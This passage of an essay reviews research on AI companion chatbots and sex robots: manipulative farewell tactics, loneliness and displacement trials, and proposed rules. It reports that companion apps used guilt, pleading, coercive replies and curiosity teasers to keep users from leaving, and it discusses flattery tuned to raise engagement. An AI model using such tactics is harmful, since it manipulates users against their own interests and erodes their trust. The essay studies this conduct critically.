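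Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the answers were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative answers. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included pleading that the companion existed only for the user and describing it grabbing the user's arm. The researchers could not tell whether designers had asked for such replies, testing had selected them, or the models had learned them from fiction.

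To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for fifteen minutes and then send a farewell. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. The other four tactics kept people for 42 to 63 seconds. These times are short, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone came back another day.

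Curiosity explained much of the teaser's effect, and anger led people to send more messages after the pushier replies. They weren't staying for enjoyment, just as people ate more on Kevin Hall's ultra-processed diet without liking the food more. Three-quarters of those who kept talking repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle has said that machines that seem to need care "push on our evolutionary buttons". *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) applies this remark to AI companions. Of the five companions in this experiment, however, the one that pleaded with people not to leave kept them for the shortest time. Pleading may work better on someone who has known a companion for months.

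In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined being the user. The pleading and coercive replies made them more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, but the teaser did not. A firm that tested all five tactics and tracked complaints as well as use would therefore probably keep the teaser, which was the most effective and the hardest to recognise as manipulation.

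### Status, affiliation and mating

Lim and colleagues' paper covers several evolved motives. It treats AI mainly as a threat to status, rather than a source of it through flattery, because AI can take jobs or make hard-won skills common. Direct evidence supports this, including an experiment in which people felt their status threatened by intelligent machines, especially ones that outperformed humans. It is plausible that AI also satisfies a desire for status, but none of this evidence shows that it does.

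The paper's evidence on affiliation, the desire to belong and have allies, is mostly about politics. In one experiment, readers found AI-written imitations of news stories as credible as real ones, and whether the news outlet shared their politics mattered more. This shows that group loyalty affects what people believe, but not that people want a chatbot for a friend. Better evidence comes from a study described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. Users of the companion app Replika rated their relationship with their AI as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. These are users' own ratings, and people who already felt distant from others may have been more likely to choose Replika.

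The direct evidence on mating is mixed. In one experiment, people who knew that AI had helped to write a dating profile trusted its owner less but found them just as attractive. This supports the idea that knowing a cue is artificial doesn't cancel the response to it. Lim and colleagues argue that a flood of attractive AI-generated faces could make people less satisfied with their partners. They rely on studies from long before generative AI, including one from 1989 in which men rated their partners as less attractive after seeing nude photographs. Larger replications in 2017 did not find that effect. In a 2023 study they also cite, people who flirted with a virtual character desired their real partners more afterwards.

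Another motive, distrust of outsiders, works against all three. Lim and colleagues predict that people will distrust humanlike AI as an outsider, and in several experiments people gave less money to machines than to humans. If they are right, making a product seem more human may also make people more suspicious of it.

### Competition on usefulness and trust

People also go back to a product because it helps them. OpenAI says it tracks return visits for this reason, and the argument is reasonable, since people also go back to a good dictionary. Flattery also makes users less likely to return when they can check the result. A programmer will soon notice if an assistant praises code that doesn't run. Someone who asks whether they were right to shout at their sister can't check the answer that way, so selection for usefulness is probably weakest in personal conversations.

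The need to keep users' trust can also lead a firm to reduce flattery, but the pressure to increase use can return. OpenAI withdrew the April update within days, and in August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users complained that it was colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

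How a firm earns money probably matters too. With advertising, every extra minute is a chance to show another advert. A subscriber usually pays the same for ten minutes a month as for a hundred hours, and the hundred hours cost the firm more in computing. A subscription business therefore has less reason to prolong a conversation and more reason to get the customer to renew. But people also renew because they are attached to a companion, and De Freitas and colleagues think advertising, subscriptions and in-app purchases all reward longer use.

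In their audit, manipulative farewells averaged 43% across the three apps with adverts and 29% across the two that sold premium features without adverts. But Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five, carries adverts, and with so few apps the difference could easily be due to chance.

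## Whether such products harm or serve their users, and what rules would follow

A product that a firm tunes to bring people back can still be good for them, depending largely on what they would otherwise be doing. A widower with no visitors gives up very little by spending an hour with a chatbot, but a student may miss an evening with friends. Researchers call the student's case displacement, meaning that time or effort spent on a machine replaces time or effort spent on human relationships.

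### Three views of artificial partners

In *Love and Sex with Robots* (2007), David Levy argued that robots could increase the happiness of people who lack a partner for reasons such as shyness or disability. No government can assign anyone a partner, so for some of these people the realistic alternative to a machine is no partner at all. Kate Devlin, a computer scientist, shares some of Levy's optimism, but in *Turned On* (2018) she suggests that designers stop copying a pornographic idea of a woman and make devices in other shapes for a wider range of people.

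Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who studies robots at De Montfort University, started the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. In her article *Sex Robot Matters*, she compares the machines to the sex trade, in which a buyer can ignore what the other person feels. She fears that owners will get used to ignoring what other people feel. In Huck's *You should probably stop having sex with robots*, she calls mechanised intimacy "a recipe for creating a future of psychopaths".

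Her argument doesn't depend on robots replacing human company, because a man who saw his friends as often as before could still become more callous. But a robot has no feelings to ignore, so the comparison with the sex trade leaves out the person whom that trade most obviously harms. Her argument therefore rests on a prediction about how owners will treat other people. In *Sex Lex Machina*, the law professor Jeannie Suk Gersen (2019) considers this an open question and mentions that robots might even train some owners to be more respectful.

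Sherry Turkle worries more about robots displacing human company. In *Alone Together* (2011), she describes people who first accept a robot as better than nothing and later come to think it better than a person, who is tiring and may let them down. If she is right, machines can enlarge the unmet need that Levy wants them to fill. For example, relatives may feel less guilty about not visiting a care home once it has robots. In a 2025 paper on "cruel companionship", James Muldoon and Jul Parke argue that AI companion firms exploit loneliness and turn intimacy into a product. Such a firm might lose customers when they stop being lonely.

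Fleischman expects great disruption but also sees uses for the machines, such as treating dangerous men. The notes to her interview with Danaher, *Fleischman on Evolutionary Psychology and Sex Robots*, describe her as a utilitarian, meaning she judges actions by their effect on overall well-being. This helps explain how she can see the same machine as both a danger and a treatment. Danaher also asked her about ethical objections to sex robots, but his notes record only the question. A utilitarian would probably ask Richardson for evidence that owners treat people worse, and would be persuaded if the evidence were good.

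Fleischman does not seem to have proposed any rules for sex robots or chatbots. Apart from the idea of treatment, the closest she has come is her hope that machines could condition people to behave better.

### Surveys of companion users

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The researchers surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where chatbots play characters, and more than 200 of them also donated chat histories. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it could not show that chatbots cause harm, although the headline suggests that they do.

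People who used the chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than people who used them for other purposes (a coefficient of −0.48). The gap was wider among those more willing to confide in a chatbot, but this result did not hold up when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot. Heavier use in general went with slightly higher well-being.

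Unhappiness may lead people to confide more in chatbots. In the donated chats, about 61% of the most revealing conversations dealt with emotional distress and 18% with suicidal thoughts. The people in those conversations were probably less happy than people who use chatbots for lighthearted role-play.

The survey also found that the link between companionship use and lower well-being was about the same whatever the size of a person's social network. This is rough evidence against the idea that companions fill a gap. If they did, companionship use should go with better outcomes among people who have few friends or relatives to confide in.

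*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is slightly more informative about timing. The researchers surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with people in person (a standardised coefficient of −0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being. This is consistent with chatbots displacing time with people. But the researchers measured current chatbot use and time with people in the same survey, so some people could have turned to chatbots after losing a friend. Earlier use did not directly predict later well-being once they accounted for current use and earlier well-being.

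Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. Of those who did, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using Character.AI. Many people therefore stop using a companion app within a year, although the heaviest users were less likely to stop.

### What trials show about cause

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

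By the end of the study, people were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. We can't conclude much from either change, because every group used a chatbot and the season might explain both. People who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. This is the most worrying result, but it is only a correlation, since people chose how long to talk.

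The randomised comparisons are less alarming, because the more humanlike chatbot was not simply more harmful. People used the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Yet for a given amount of use, voice users ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent. The differences in loneliness were tiny, with coefficients of 0.04 or less on a scale from 1 to 4.

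Other experiments support the optimists, at least over short periods. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas, who also led the farewell study, and his colleagues measured people's loneliness before and after they used a companion. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a companion relieved loneliness more than YouTube, journaling or a task-based assistant, and about as much as a human stranger. The same paper cites a study in which texting a randomly assigned human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. The human pairs had met briefly face to face, which may have helped.

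A product that makes people feel better could also make them less interested in other people. PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy* reports experiments in which people who imagined using an emotionally intelligent chatbot reported psychological benefits but less desire for offline relationships. Both effects were stronger when they imagined the chatbot appearing in their own room through augmented reality. That may matter for sex robots, which would be physically present, although reactions to an imagined chatbot are weak evidence of how people would respond to living with one.

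The most useful trial for Fleischman's argument is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. 2,026 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

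At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the difference was only 4 points. Yet people with a warmer version felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and they became keener to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", as it can with drugs or gambling. A month of regular use did not discernibly benefit people's psychological or social health.

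This is some of the best evidence that social cues from a machine can create a desire without satisfying the need behind it. People also liked the moderately warm version best, which suggests that warmth, like flattery, becomes less appealing when there is too much of it. An evolved desire for friendliness seems to come with some suspicion of people or machines that are too friendly too soon.

### Displacement by a useful machine

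None of these trials took AI away from existing users. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for one day or fourteen, with a browser extension blocking the main services.

Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely and saw people in person 0.18 standard deviations more often. Both effects are small, but the difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. This is the strongest causal evidence for displacement.

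The study isn't conclusive. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which could have affected their answers. In the one-day group, 26% dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% in the other group. The study also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it may have missed the most attached users.

The result fits the conclusion of the argument about evolved desires, that chatbots can displace human contact, better than it fits the premises about why they do. About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. During the two weeks, some asked relatives for recipes or worked through ideas with colleagues. They had lost these small occasions for human contact because ChatGPT was useful, and nothing suggests that its flattery had attracted them. An assistant could therefore displace people without being a supernormal stimulus. If so, making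 chatbots less seductive would prevent only part of the loss.

Heavy use does not amount to addiction either. The review that Dolan describes, led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo, used strict definitions of attachment and addiction, and therefore found that neither had been established. Attachment means that a person wants to stay close to someone, turns to them in distress, feels secure enough with their support to explore the world, and suffers when separated from them. Problematic use means losing control of a habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing it despite harm.

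The review is a reason to use the words carefully, but it is weak evidence that addiction never happens. It covered only twelve studies, and its authors had to reconstruct their search after losing the original records. One study surveyed students who used Replika. About 90% reported loneliness, and 90% felt at least moderate social support from the chatbot, so Levy and Turkle could each cite the survey to support their views.

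### Bans on sex robots

Few laws deal specifically with sex robots. According to City Journal, the CREEPER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would ban the import and sale of child-like dolls and robots but not adult ones. A handful of countries have already banned child-like dolls. The article favours more caution about adult robots too, and points out that the number of Americans reaching military age will shrink by 13% between 2025 and 2041. But everyone who will turn 18 by 2041 is already alive, so robots cannot change that figure through the birth rate.

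If Fleischman is right that sex robots appeal to strong evolved desires, a ban could work better than advice, because it wouldn't rely on people resisting something they badly want. Sex robots are also large and expensive, so customs officers can stop them more easily than software. But the desires would remain, and some buyers would turn to pornography, chatbots or an illegal market. A ban would also rule out treating dangerous men with robots before anyone had tested whether this works, and it would take a comfort away from Levy's lonely buyers without offering another.

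If Richardson is right that owners learn contempt for women from robots, a ban may be justified despite these drawbacks. Her case therefore needs evidence about owners' behaviour, which the chatbot trials do not provide.

### Rules for companion chatbots

In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari argue that people worry too much about AI that subverts human control and too little about AI that seduces. California has started to regulate companion chatbots. Its law, which took effect in January 2026, requires firms to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Firms must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If a firm knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured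 by a violation can sue.

If Fleischman is right that people respond to social cues even when they know a machine produces them, reminding them that it's a machine will change little. A reminder to take a break may help someone who already wants to stop, like the smoker in Knox and colleagues' example. But most people in the trials would never have seen a reminder that appears after three hours. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged less than 28 minutes of ChatGPT a day.

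An early draft of the California bill dealt more directly with conditioning, which interests Fleischman. It would have required firms to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. Skinner had found that animals keep pressing a lever for a long time when the food comes unpredictably. Legislators removed the requirement before the bill passed.

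Limits on engagement targets would act on the process that makes products seductive, so they fit the premises better than reminders do. A regulator could forbid firms to choose between versions of a companion by time spent or return visits, but firms would then need another measure, and a good one is hard to choose. Ratings after a first conversation would favour warm versions, whose advantage in the trial by Kirk and colleagues mostly disappeared within a month. Later ratings would be better than early ones, though later return visits could be worse, because people may come back to something they no longer enjoy much.

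China has gone further with its 2026 rules on humanlike AI services. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that prohibited firms from designing services with the goal of replacing human contact or encouraging dependence. The draft also required firms to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene in serious cases, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily.

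A ban on design goals would miss firms that never had such a goal and just kept whichever version people used most. Assessing dependence addresses the outcome directly, but it means monitoring people's most private conversations, and a lonely person might lose their main comfort because software misread them. The right to leave is easier to enforce, because an inspector could repeat the farewell test that De Freitas and colleagues ran. If people do respond to pleading or curiosity before they have time to think, removing these cues should help. The gain per conversation would be small, because even the most effective tactic kept people for less than two minutes.

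European law leaves gaps as well. The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge notes that the EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not emotions expressed in typed chat. The Act also prohibits manipulation that causes significant harm, a ban that could apply to some companions. A regulator would have to prove the harm, but most evidence so far concerns small average effects.

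Protecting minors is the least controversial remedy. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey in which 12% of 1,060 teenagers had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025. Yet the main trials studied adults, so the case for special protection rests mostly on caution. Fleischman's premises also give little reason to stop at 18, because adults have the same desires. A better reason to treat teenagers differently is that they are still learning to make friends and cope with rejection, and may lose more if a machine replaces that practice. An age limit could work for them even if adults remained just as susceptible, but only if firms can tell how old their users are.

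Zhao and colleagues would prefer assistants that actively support human contact, which is close to Fleischman's hope for machines that condition people well. But suggesting contact may not be enough. In the MIT trial, the text version of ChatGPT suggested social activities in about 15% of its messages, more often than the voice versions did, and its users still ended up slightly lonelier. Fleischman's advice about rewards points to something stronger, such as a companion that gives its warmest replies after the user has phoned a friend. A firm that judged its products by how much time people spent on them would have little reason to sell such a companion.
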